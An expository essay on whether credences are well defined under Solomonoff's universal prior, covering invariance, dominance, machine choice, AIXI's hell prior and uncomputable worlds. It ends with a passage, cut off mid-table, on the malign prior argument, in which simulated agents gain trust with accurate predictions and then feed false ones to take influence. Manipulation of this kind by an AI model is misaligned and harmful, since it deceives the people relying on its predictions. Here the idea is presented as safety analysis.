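# Whether probabilities are well defined under Solomonoff-style priors, and what manipulable priors imply for self-reported credences

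## The universal prior and the idea of a correct credence

The universal prior is a rule for assigning probabilities to sequences of observations before anyone has made them. Ray Solomonoff set out the idea in a 1960 report and developed it in journal papers in 1964. Under his rule, a sequence has a high probability if a short computer program can produce it. Most of the technical literature treats the rule as an ideal of prediction, but it is also a possible answer to the philosophical question of what could make one person's probability estimate right and another's wrong.

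The estimates at issue are credences, which are a person's degrees of belief in claims, on a scale from 0 to 1. Matolcsi (2026), in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, begins with a 10% chance of rain tomorrow. The number can't refer to quantum randomness in the weather, because the speaker has no idea how large the quantum effects are. Reading it as a frequency works fairly well for rain, if someone can say which past days were similar enough to tomorrow, but it is hard to see which past cases to count for the chance that the Russia-Ukraine war ends in 2026. That leaves the view that the number only describes the speaker's state of mind. Matolcsi finds this view appealing, but then imagines a man who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. If credences are subjective like a taste for vanilla ice cream, nobody can tell this man he is mistaken, yet Matolcsi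 thinks he is, in some sense that needs explaining.

The ordinary rules of probability don't supply the explanation. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) reviews the two standard arguments that degrees of belief must obey those rules. The Dutch book argument is that a person with inconsistent credences will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The other argument is a theorem Cox published in 1946, which derives the rules from a few conditions on degrees of belief. Both arguments concern whether a person's credences are consistent with each other. A man who gives 50% to Bigfoot's presence and 50% to its absence, and adjusts his other beliefs to match, follows the rules.

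People with different evidence can reasonably hold different beliefs. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two people drawing balls from the same urn. One sees 50 white and 20 black, the other sees 30 white and 40 black, and they reasonably end up with different beliefs about the urn. The Bigfoot believer can't defend his belief this way, because he has made the same sort of observations as everyone else.

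### Priors and the problem of induction

What is left to criticise is where he started. A prior is the credence that a person gives a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. Updating multiplies each prior by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to what happened, then rescales so that the total is 1:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_i P(E\mid H_i)\,P(H_i)}$$

If two hypotheses assigned the same probability to all the evidence so far, updating on that evidence leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. This is the problem of induction in Bayesian form. Matolcsi's example compares the hypothesis that the sun rises every day with the hypothesis that it rises every day until June 1, 2026 and never again. On May 31 both fitted the record equally well, so anyone who expected the sun to keep rising did so because of their prior. Similarly, every past observation of a room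 without Bigfoot is consistent with the hypothesis that no room contains Bigfoot except this one, now.

There is more than one way to give all hypotheses equal weight, so doing so is less neutral than it looks. Suppose someone draws 1,000 balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white ones. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that a person who is indifferent over the number of black balls drawn makes 0 and 500 equally likely. A person who is indifferent over sequences of draws makes 500 likelier by a factor of about $10^{300}$, since that many sequences contain 500 black balls and only one contains none. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal weighting is impossible because no equal positive weights add up to 1, so some hypotheses must get more weight than others. Occam's razor, the traditional answer, favors the simple ones, and Solomonoff offered a definition of "simple".

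### The definition

A program, here, is a finite string of 0s and 1s that a computer reads as instructions. The computer reads its input and writes its output from left to right, and it can't erase what it has written. A universal machine is a computer of this type that can imitate any other once it has read a prefix describing that machine, much as a laptop can run Python programs once it has a Python interpreter. The complexity of an object, written $K$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a given universal machine. A string of a million 0s has low complexity. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of around a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

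Now fix a universal machine $U$ and feed it fair coin tosses as input. $M(x)$ is the probability that the output begins with the string $x$. A particular program of length $\ell$ turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\mathrm{length}(p)}$$

where the star means that the output starts with $x$ and may go on. The sum runs over minimal programs, meaning those that no longer produce $x$ if they lose any bits from the end. Some such restriction is necessary. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, and if each had weight $2^{-n}$ every length would contribute a total of 1 and the whole would be infinite. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, report that Solomonoff first patched this with an ad hoc correction factor, and that the difficulty disappears on machines of the kind described above.

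The predicted probability that a 1 follows $x$ is $M(x1)/M(x)$, the share of the surviving weight on programs that print a 1 next. The shares for 1 and 0 add up to slightly less than 1, because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Hutter makes them add up to 1 by dividing by $M(x0)+M(x1)$ instead.

As a toy example, let 1 stand for a morning with a sunrise and 0 for a morning without one, and suppose that only three programs produce any output.

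| Program | Length | Output | Weight | Share after 1 | Share after 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1111111… | 1/8 | 4/7 | 4/5 |
| B | 5 bits | 1111000… | 1/32 | 1/7 | 1/5 |
| C | 4 bits | 1010101… | 1/16 | 2/7 | 0 |

All three programs are consistent with one sunrise, so $M(1)=7/32$. A and B both print another 1, so the probability of a second sunrise is $(5/32)/(7/32)=5/7$. The second sunrise eliminates C. The third and fourth mornings don't change the relative weights of A and B, because both programs print the same bits for them. The probability of a sunrise on the fifth morning is 4/5, because B is two bits longer than A and so has a quarter of its weight. Real exceptions take more bits to specify. Unless the day has some short description, picking it out from a million takes about 20 bits, which reduces a hypothesis's weight by a factor of about a million.

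On the proposal that Matolcsi examines and later rejects, a person's credence is a guess at the probability that $M$ would give, conditional on everything the person has observed. The Bigfoot believer's 50% is a bad guess at that probability because the program that puts Bigfoot next door right now needs an extra clause.

Nobody can compute $M(x)$ exactly. A search that runs all programs in parallel can approach it from below, adding weight each time another program prints $x$, but nobody can tell at any stage how far the estimate is from the true value. Matolcsi sets this difficulty aside, which is reasonable because a quantity can serve as a standard even if nobody can compute it. Rathmanner and Hutter go further and call the prior "completely objective". That seems too strong, because a program's length is defined only relative to a chosen machine.

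### What the theorems guarantee

The choice of machine matters less than one might fear, at least in the long run. Let $T$ be any other machine and $r_T$ the prefix that makes $U$ imitate it. Every program for $T$ then becomes a program for $U$ that is longer by the length of $r_T$, and so, for every string $x$,

$$M_U(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-\mathrm{length}(r_T)}\,M_T(x)$$

If $T$ is universal too, a prefix in the opposite direction gives the reverse inequality. Changing the machine therefore changes the weight of any string by at most a constant factor, however long the string is. This is the invariance theorem. It assumes that both machines are universal in the strong sense just used, where a single prefix is enough for one machine to imitate another. The constant depends on the pair of machines, and the theorem puts no general limit on its size. A 20-bit prefix, for example, allows a factor of about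 a million.

The next result, dominance, compares $M$ with a single hypothesis. Let $\rho$ be any probability distribution over sequences that a program can compute, and let $K(\rho)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes it. Then, for every $x$,

$$M(x)\ \ge\ 2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

up to a constant factor that doesn't depend on $x$, as *On the Existence and Convergence Computable Universal Priors* states it. The reason is simple. $M$ is equivalent, up to such a factor, to a weighted sum over all these hypotheses in which $\rho$ has weight $2^{-K(\rho)}$, and a sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. In practice this means that no computable hypothesis starts at zero, and that the handicap is a one-off. Someone who had bet on $\rho$ from the outset would be ahead of $M$ by a factor of roughly $2^{K(\rho)}$ at most, after ten observations or after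 ten billion.

Dominance leads to the error bound, which is the main reason for taking $M$ seriously as a predictor. Suppose that the observations are binary and that their true source is a computable distribution $\mu$. At each step, take the gap between the probability that $M$ (normalised as above) assigns to a 1 and the probability that $\mu$ assigns to it, and square it. Hutter gives the bound on the expected total over an unlimited run of predictions, which goes back to a paper of Solomonoff's from 1978:

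$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big]\ <\ \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The proof bounds the squared gap at each step by half the two predictions' relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Relative entropies add up along a sequence, so their expected total over the first $n$ steps equals the expected value of $\ln\big(\mu(x_{1:n})/M(x_{1:n})\big)$. By dominance, that logarithm is at most $K(\mu)\ln 2$ plus a constant, which Hutter carries through the derivation.

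For a source with a complexity of 100 bits, the expected total squared error is less than 35, ignoring the constant. Each prediction that is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of such predictions is at most about 3,500, however long the sequence. This is very good for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the source. But the bound does not determine when the bad predictions occur, and the prediction for a single question about the next room could be one of them.

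The bound also requires the source to be computable. Rathmanner and Hutter defend this requirement by arguing that every physical system we know of is computable, while Matolcsi calls it a kind of arbitrary assumption. Another limit is that the convergence that follows from the bound holds with probability 1, so there can be exceptional sequences. In *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability* (2003), Hutter offered 128 euros to anyone who could settle whether the predictions converge on every sequence that passes all effective tests of randomness. *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequence* (2020) shows that, for a particular choice of universal prior, they fail to converge on at least one such sequence. Because the exceptions have total probability zero under the true source, they matter much less for the meaning of a credence than the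 fact that the bound doesn't establish how accurate any individual prediction is.

The proof uses little of Solomonoff's construction. Gács and Vitányi remark that dominance alone is enough. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that some priors have the dominance property but do not come from any universal machine by Solomonoff's construction, and they leave open whether his narrower class has any advantage for prediction. So the error bound supports using some dominant prior, but it can't single out one set of weights as correct.

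### Programs or probability distributions

The universal prior comes in two versions, and informal discussions often slide between them. In the definition above, each program has one fixed output, and all the uncertainty is about which program is running. The alternative is a sum over probability distributions $\nu$, so that a hypothesis can be something like "each toss is fair":

$$\xi(x)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

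(Strictly, the sum also includes distributions that a program can only approximate from below, and ones that allow for the sequence stopping.)

For predicting sequences, the two types of prior agree up to a constant factor, because many long programs with fixed outputs can together act as one random hypothesis, such as a fair coin. For example, suppose an instruction to copy the rest of the input to the output is $c$ bits long. A program that uses it to produce one particular record of $n$ tosses also needs those $n$ bits, so its weight is $2^{-c-n}$. There are $2^n$ possible records, so these programs have a total weight of $2^{-c}$ however large $n$ becomes, spread evenly over the records as a fair coin requires. Wood and colleagues prove that every program-type prior exactly equals some weighted sum over distributions, and that every such sum whose weights a program can approximate from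 below is the program-type prior of some universal machine.

Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered symbols are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered symbols are random. The probability that $M$ assigns to the correct next symbol tends to 1/2 on the random symbols and to 1 on the digits of π.

The agreement holds only if the sum includes every program. Someone who assumes that the observations came from one *short* program leaves out the long programs that stand in for chance, and will expect random-looking data to have a hidden pattern. Matolcsi says in the comments to his post that he used the simple-program version because he usually met it in informal discussion, and that the version over distributions may be more standard in academia. He thinks the difference matters to only one of his objections, which concerns how many bits it takes to specify where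 in the world an observer is.

The versions can also disagree about hypotheses while agreeing about observations. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ with the probability that random code happens to implement $\nu$. These are different priors, but they lead to the same predictions up to a constant. The discussion below the post gives a small example with distributions $\nu_0$, $\nu_1$ and their even mixture $\nu$. A prior with a third on each and a prior with a half on each of $\nu_0$ and $\nu_1$ assign the same probability to every possible sequence, but the first gives $\nu$ a credence of 1/3 and the second gives it 0. Lang adds an argument, credited to Cole Wyeth, that changing the machine can shift the random-code weights by an unbounded factor but the $2^{-K}$ weights only by a bounded one. A credence about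 what someone will observe is therefore better defined than a credence about which hypothesis is true.

One objection to using the universal prior as a standard is that it leaves many credences undetermined, because the theorems fix $M$ only up to a constant factor and a real decision may depend on that factor. The other is that the prior is manipulable, because some of the programs in the sum describe worlds containing agents who could try to influence the predictions.

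## What the universal prior leaves undetermined

Someone who calls probabilities "ill-defined" under the universal prior could mean any of four things. The probability of an event may have no unique value, because it depends on the choice of universal machine. The probabilities of the possible next observations may add up to less than 1. There may be a correct value that nobody can compute. Or the value may be definite but open to influence by agents inside some of the hypotheses.

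The other complaints are about the definition of $M$, and they vary widely in seriousness. The complaint about influence is about reliability. Manipulation would make the prior's probabilities less reliable without making them less well defined, just as the ballots in a stuffed ballot box can be counted exactly but the count is a bad guide to what the voters wanted. Whether manipulation can happen depends on what the agents in those hypotheses could and would do.

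### The choice of machine

The Bigfoot believer's hypothesis needs the extra clause "except this room, now". Suppose that on a universal machine $U$ this clause makes the hypothesis's shortest program 30 bits longer than that of the ordinary hypothesis. If the shortest programs contribute most of the probability, the odds on Bigfoot are about 1 to a billion. On a machine $V$ whose language has a shorter expression for the clause, the gap might be only 10 bits. The 20-bit reduction multiplies the odds by $2^{20}$, about a million, so they become 1 to 1,024. If a machine's language removes the whole 30-bit gap, the odds are even and the man's 50% is about right on that machine.

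His experience doesn't count against $V$, since both hypotheses fitted every empty room so far. $V$ also meets the definition of a universal machine. A designer can add shortcuts to any universal language by putting a 1 in front of every existing program and reserving programs that start with 0 for the shortcuts. Each old program becomes one bit longer, and the new machine can still imitate every other machine.

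Less extreme credences are more fragile. A credence of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9. If a change of language shifts the odds by 2 bits in its favor, they become 4 to 9, or 31%. A shift of 20 bits raises the credence above 99.999%.

The usual reply is that these differences disappear as evidence comes in. Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), note that when the observations follow a deterministic computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant. Sven Neth, in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), supports the reply with a 1962 theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. If two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events and both update on the same growing record, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of sequences with total probability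 zero. Universal priors give probability zero to the same events because of the invariance theorem.

This works for any fixed pair of machines, but for any date, some machines still disagree about the next day. A decision today has to be made before the evidence that would end the disagreement arrives, since $U$ and $V$ agree about the next room only after somebody has opened the door. The same dispute came up in the comments on Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. One commenter wrote that real-world data soon swamp any reasonable prior. Another answered that if gathering enough data were the solution, nobody would have to talk about Solomonoff induction at all.

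### Bad machines for an agent that acts

The reply is even weaker when the person choosing a credence also chooses what to do. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI starts from a universal prior over environments and picks the action with the highest expected future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that can make an agent follow any given computable rule, such as "always press the left button". The prior includes an environment they call hell, which behaves normally while the agent follows the rule but gives no reward, forever, once the agent breaks it. Hell gets a weight of 1/2 and an ordinary universal prior gets a weight of $\varepsilon/2$, where $\varepsilon$ is any small positive number. While the agent follows the rule, both parts make the same predictions, so evidence never changes their relative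 weights, and hell's share stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. If the agent breaks the rule, only the ordinary part can still give reward, so the expected value of breaking it is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore follows the rule whenever it expects more than $\varepsilon$ from doing so.

With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that disobeying the rule leads to hell, so it follows the rule unless the reward it expects from doing so is close to zero. Leike and Hutter apply this to a game in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A rule that gets only every third bit right averages 1/3 per bit and random guessing averages 1/2, but an agent with this prior never tries guessing.

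AIXI's forecasts of the rewards from its own behavior still converge on the truth, but it can stay wrong forever about what would have happened if it had acted differently. Many of the credences people act on also concern actions they haven't taken. Someone who never leaves a job gets little evidence about how leaving would have gone, so the influence of their prior may never disappear.

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the hell prior and the indifference prior unnatural, but the hell prior's machine is harder to exclude. The indifference prior makes every action look equally good to an agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps, and it is fair to say that only a perverse machine would produce it. That machine reads $m$ extra bits at the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's actions, so it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. For the hell prior, Leike and Hutter calculate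 how long a prefix its machine and the ordinary machine need to imitate each other. The ordinary machine needs at most enough bits to describe itself, the rule and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant. The hell prior's machine needs at most $-\log_2\varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon=0.01$. If the rule is simple, both prefixes can be fairly short, so a ban on long prefixes might not exclude the hell prior's machine.

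### Looking for a natural machine

One suggestion in the discussion of Dai's post was to average over all universal machines. There are infinitely many, so the average needs weights, and someone has to choose them. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to get the weights from the machines themselves. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard to emulate. He considered a process that jumps at random from one universal computer to another, with a jump more likely when the program needed for the emulation is shorter. If the share of time spent at each computer settled to a fixed value in the long run, a computer that is hard to emulate would get a small share. Those shares could then serve as weights that don't depend on anyone's taste.

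Müller proves that no such set of long-run shares exists for the set of all computers. He also thinks the reason for the failure suggests that every other attempt must fail in principle, but the theorem covers only one method. He finds that restricting the process to a subclass of computers may remove part of the dependence, but somebody has to pick the subclass. Another option is to accept only machines that a given reference machine can imitate with a short prefix, but Leike and Hutter point out that this moves the choice to the reference machine.

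A more relaxed defence is that the machines people would actually choose don't differ much. A commenter on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* says that if he picks a representation that looks simple to him, such as Turing's own, he doesn't really doubt that it is within "a few thousand bits" of the right one. This bound is tolerable for a lifetime's prediction errors but useless for a single question, where even 2,000 bits allow the odds to differ by a factor of about $10^{600}$.

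But that figure is probably far too pessimistic for most questions. Changing the language shifts the odds between two rival programs only to the extent that it changes the difference in their lengths. If translation adds 2,000 bits to both programs, their odds stay the same. Python, C and Turing's original machine all lack a short expression for Bigfoot being in this room now, so a program that includes this exception needs extra code in each of them.

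Suppose, as a guess, that gaps vary by 5 bits among the languages people find natural. Odds of 1 to a billion for Bigfoot could then rise to at most about 1 to 30 million, so the believer is wrong in all of these languages. A 10% credence could be anything from 0.3% to 78%. The probability of rain tomorrow would vary less, because a long record of similar days has already tested the rival forecasting rules against each other. A question about how a particular war ends has no such record, so the choice of language could largely determine the probability.

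The defence also depends on the word "natural". Another commenter in the same discussion observes that for any class of programs that people find complicated, someone can design a language that expresses them briefly, along with a whole family of related languages that need only short programs to translate between them. A language could use a gigabyte-long code for NAND, one of the simplest logical operations, and save its short codes for things that seem complicated to us. Each language in such a family would count as fairly natural relative to the others. So the agreement among Python, C and Turing's machine may show that people who share a sense of simplicity build similar tools. The Bigfoot believer is still mistaken by that shared sense of simplicity, but it is a standard that people bring to the prior.

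### What the form of the prior justifies

The fair coin tosses in the definition of $M$ may themselves give a reason to favor simplicity. They make inputs of equal length equally likely, which looks like the principle of indifference between possibilities we have no reason to distinguish. They also make shorter inputs more likely than longer ones, which looks like Occam's razor. Solomonoff appealed to both facts.

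Sterkenburg (2017), in *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability*, proves that universal priors can be defined without using fair coin tosses as the machine's input. If the coin instead lands on 1 with probability 0.9, three 1s have a probability of 0.729 and three 0s a probability of 0.001, so inputs of the same length are no longer equally likely. Shorter inputs are no longer always likelier either, since a run of twenty 1s (12%) is likelier than a run of two 0s (1%). Yet for every universal machine that receives fair tosses, another universal machine produces exactly the same prior from the biased ones, and vice versa. The result holds for any computable source of random bits that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability.

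The whole family of universal priors is therefore the same whichever coin one starts with. Sterkenburg concludes that properties derived from the fair coin are artifacts of one way of writing the priors, and that this undermines the appeals to indifference and Occam's razor insofar as they rest on those properties. Simple hypotheses might still deserve more credence for some other reason.

Sterkenburg also rejects an argument that the weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ are the best ones for a sum over hypotheses. Hutter preferred them essentially because, up to a constant factor, they are at least as large as any other weights that a program can approximate from below. Sterkenburg shows that every universal prior of this kind can be written with weights that have the same property, so the property is no reason to prefer one prior over another.

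A more modest argument for favoring short programs doesn't rely on coin flips. Commenters on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue on LessWrong, point out that at most 1,000 programs can each have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, because the total can't exceed 1, and that a similar limit holds for any other positive threshold. So for any program with positive weight, all but finitely many others must weigh less. Since there are only finitely many programs of any given length, very long programs must on the whole have tiny weights. This is true, but it doesn't determine the order of weights within any finite group of programs, so someone could swap the weights of the two Bigfoot programs without contradicting it.

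### Probabilities that add up to less than 1

Even on a fixed machine, $M(x0)+M(x1)$ can be less than $M(x)$ because some programs print $x$ and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify these programs in general, so they can't simply be excluded.

Suppose that after $x$, programs that print 0 next have 30% of the surviving weight, programs that print 1 have 50%, and programs that print nothing more have 20%. There are at least three ways to report these weights.

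| Treatment of the missing 20% | Probability of 0 | Probability of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out of both (unnormalised) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Rescale so that the two add up to 1 (normalised) | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Treat it as ignorance | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

The normalised figure for 1 is $0.5/(0.3+0.5)=0.625$. Giving the whole missing share to 1 produces the upper figure of 0.7. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the next bit is 1. A buyer who uses the unnormalised figure of 0.5 should decline it, while one who uses the normalised figure should buy it. On the ignorance reading, the ticket is worth between 50 and 70 cents, so the buyer needs a further rule to decide.

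Normalising keeps the ratio of 5 to 3 between the two outcomes, so they can still be compared directly, but nothing shows that the silent programs would have split in that ratio. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write that there doesn't seem to be a canonical way to redistribute the missing weight. Some earlier work on AIXI treated the missing weight as the chance that the sequence ends or that the agent dies. Adding "the sequence ends" as a third outcome makes the probabilities add up to 1, but Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing weight tends to match an agent's real chance of dying.

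They propose that treating the missing weight as total ignorance is just as natural as the death reading. The prior then describes the set of all distributions that give every event at least the probability that $M$ gives it. They value an action by its lowest expected utility over this set, though they acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. One advantage of this method is that, under certain conditions, a program can approximate the resulting values from below, which isn't always possible on the death reading.

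The reading can change what an agent should do. In an example of Wyeth and Hutter's, the agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step or try for a reward of 2, and each try has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ counts for $2^{-t}$ of its face value. Always playing safe is worth $1/2+1/4+\dots=1$. If an ending means death, always taking the risk is worth

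$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac{2}{3}$$

so the agent should play safe. If an ending only means that the model has stopped making predictions, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, because no smaller reward exists in this example. Wyeth and Hutter note that the risky policy is then worth more than 2/3. It comes to 4/3, which makes it the better choice. When rewards can't be negative and 0 is one of the possible rewards, the two readings agree, because the worst continuation then pays the same as death.

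This is probably the least damaging complaint about the definition. When the observations come from a computable source, the shares for 0 and 1 approach the source's own probabilities, which add up to 1. So with a long record, the missing share will usually be much smaller than 20%. That isn't assured for a one-off question, but the gap between 0.5 and 0.7 is still small compared with the difference that changing the machine can make.

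### Approximations that need not agree

Defenders also have a standard reply to the objection that nobody can compute $M$. They say that $M$ is an ideal and that people can use computable approximations to it. Solomonoff called it a kind of gold standard. Neth's dilemma is that this reply undercuts their reply about the choice of machine, because the approximations may never converge.

A usable approximation to the universal prior must be computable, so that it delivers numbers in a finite time. It should also be a proper probability distribution, or its user will be open to a Dutch book. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every such distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. To construct the sequence, start with 0 and keep adding whichever bit is less likely to come next under the distribution. Each added bit has a probability of at most 1/2 given the bits before it,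 so the whole sequence has probability zero. The sequence is computable because the distribution is.

Suppose a forecaster always gives 90% probability to a repeat of the last bit. Putnam's recipe, which always picks the bit the forecaster considers less likely, produces 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and the forecaster gives each new bit 10% forever. A colleague starts with half her credence on the same rule and half on strict alternation. After a few bits of the same sequence, she is nearly certain that the next bit will differ from the last, so their forecasts are further apart than when they started.

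Blackwell and Dubins's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the two forecasters disagree about which events have probability zero. Two approximations to the universal prior can differ in the same way, whether they come from different machines or from different methods of approximating the same machine. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart about such cases. If one distribution gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it must also give positive probability to the two moving toward maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence. If we accepted only approximations that agree on which events have probability zero, then by Putnam's argument they would all rule out some computable sequence in advance, whereas the universal prior was appealing because it rules out none.

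Neth considers the objection that approximations are just tools for estimating one's real credences, which are the values of $M$. He replies that he doubts a physical being can have an uncomputable prior. That is a good answer if the universal prior is meant to describe the beliefs of a person or a machine. It has less force against the proposal that a credence is a *guess* at the value of $M$, since people can guess at quantities they can't compute. Neth's argument also shows only that approximations aren't guaranteed to agree, not that sensible ones will in fact diverge.

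Under the guessing proposal, nobody can tell whose guess is closer. Each program a search finds improves the estimate of $M(x)$, but a prediction is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$. The estimated ratio rises when the search finds a program that prints 1 next and falls when it finds one that prints 0, so more searching can make the estimate worse for a while, with no sign that this has happened. If two people settle on 10% and 30% for the same event, they disagree about a definite value, but no procedure is sure to settle the disagreement.

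### Worlds that no program can compute

The last gap is that the prior leaves out hypotheses about worlds that do things no program can do. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai argues against leaving them out, using the example of an alien with a device. In the simplest version, the device is a halting oracle, which correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the prior gives no weight to the hypothesis that the device is a true oracle. Yet if the device gave the right answer in thousands of tests, most people would give that hypothesis some credence.

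A larger set of hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. Dai's own version starts from a prior that covers everything describable in a powerful formal logic. Alfred Tarski proved that such a logic can't define truth for its own statements. A device that decides the truth of all those statements therefore has no description in the logic, and the prior gives it probability zero. Dai thinks any formal rule of induction will have a similar limitation.

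The case harms predictions less than it seems to. One commenter on Dai's post describes a computable strategy for using the alien's answers. If the alien says that a program never stops, the strategy predicts that it won't. If the alien says that the program does stop, the strategy gives it a small chance of stopping at each step. It mixes these predictions with a fallback in case the alien is a fraud. Because the observer sees the alien's answers, the universal prior includes this strategy and will come to give it most of the weight if it keeps working. The strategy can't work out the device's next answer in every case, but nobody can without an oracle.

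The logarithmic score rates forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. A commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* points out that, by this score, the universal prior does at least as well in the long run as any computable forecaster, up to a constant, on any sequence, including those no program can produce. This follows from dominance, which doesn't depend on where the observations come from. So if the world is uncomputable, the prior's predictions are no longer guaranteed to approach the truth, but it is still guaranteed that no computable forecaster will do much better.

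$M$ assigns a probability to the outcome of any finite series of tests on the device, but it can't be used to confirm or correct a credence about what the device *is*, such as "I give 5% to its being a true halting oracle."

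## How a hypothesis containing agents gains weight

Some of the programs in Solomonoff's sum describe whole worlds, and some of those worlds contain agents. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the malign prior argument in a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* He argued that programs containing agents may have most of the weight when somebody uses the prior for an important decision, and that those agents would have the motive and the means to corrupt the predictions.

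Christiano imagines that in 2020 people build a camera for an AI system, collect a long sequence of bits from it, and use the universal prior to predict the next ones, with a lot of money depending on the result. The straightforward hypothesis is that the bits come from a camera in a world with our laws of physics. Those laws may have a short description, but the program also needs a pointer, which specifies where in the world to read the observations. Christiano notes that even picking out Earth from the other planets takes some information, and picking out one sensor takes much more. When the pointer is long, a shorter program may be able to produce the same bits less directly.

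*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates the indirect way with an invented programming language. It works like Python, except that the programmer must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type exec once with its letters repeated and put ordinary Python in the quotation marks. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, nearly all of its shortest programs would bypass them.

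Xu then lists four ways to predict what a person will type next. A program could simulate the person and their surroundings, the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate this one. The first takes the least computation, but the universal prior weights programs only by length. Since the universe probably had simpler starting conditions than the Earth, a program that simulates all of it may be shorter, even with the extra bits needed to locate the person. The fourth program could be shorter still if the other universe is very simple.

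### From simple laws to a false prediction

The argument starts from the claim that a world where agents evolve takes only a few bits to describe. Christiano expects that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can probably run physical worlds that can support life. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbors are on. A program for such a world need not mention agents, but both authors expect agents to appear and gradually take control of more of their world, since most goals are easier to reach with more resources.

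After a very long time, the agents understand their physics completely and notice that it has a short description in certain programming languages. They infer that anyone whose universal prior uses one of those languages gives their world a high weight. Nobody has to run their world for this to be true. A person who estimates the prior is estimating, among other things, what that world's program prints, and this output depends on what the inhabitants do. Christiano has in mind users who reason about the prior abstractly, because nobody can run all the programs. He grants that the agents have a reason to act only if this reasoning tracks their choices closely enough.

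The agents then need to guess where a program would read bits out of their world. Xu calls such a place an output channel. In Xu's example, a program in the prior simulates our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic meter of iron on the Moon and a 0 otherwise. People could control what this program prints by moving iron. The rule is complicated, so the program has very little weight. Agents who wanted influence would look for simpler rules. In the Game of Life, they might control cells close to the ones that were on at the start. They could also send the same message through many channels at once.

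The agents send a prediction of somebody else's observations. To do this, they search other universes for people who use the universal prior for important decisions, especially people whose version of the prior favors the agents' own world, where Christiano says they have "the most leverage". If the search succeeds, they pick one of these users at random, with a higher chance for the more important ones, and send the bits that user will observe. As long as the bits are right, the user's evidence doesn't count against the agents' world. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, quotes Christiano's description of the search and doubts that agents in a computable world could carry it out.

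When the user reaches a decision the agents care about, the agents send a false prediction. Xu gives the example of a user deciding which computer program to write and run next, a decision the agents could use to get themselves written into the user's world. Christiano suspects that some civilizations would keep making accurate predictions forever, but that most would have an agenda.

### The accounting in bits

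Whether any of this affects a prediction depends on program length. The plain hypothesis has a length of roughly

$$K(\text{our laws})+K(\text{our starting conditions})+K(\text{pointer to the observer})$$

and the malign hypothesis has a length of roughly

$$K(\text{their laws})+K(\text{their starting conditions})+K(\text{pointer to their output})$$

where each term counts only the bits needed once the earlier terms are known. The malign program doesn't have to describe our laws or our camera, because the agents work those out themselves. But their output has to match *this* observer. If they choose at random among $N$ equally attractive users, each user gets only $1/N$ of the weight, which has the same effect as adding $\log_2 N$ bits to the program.

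The following numbers are invented, to show how the sum works.

| Part | Plain hypothesis | Malign hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Laws | 300 bits | 320 bits |
| Starting conditions | 100 bits | 110 bits |
| Pointer to the observer or the output channel | 200 bits | 120 bits |
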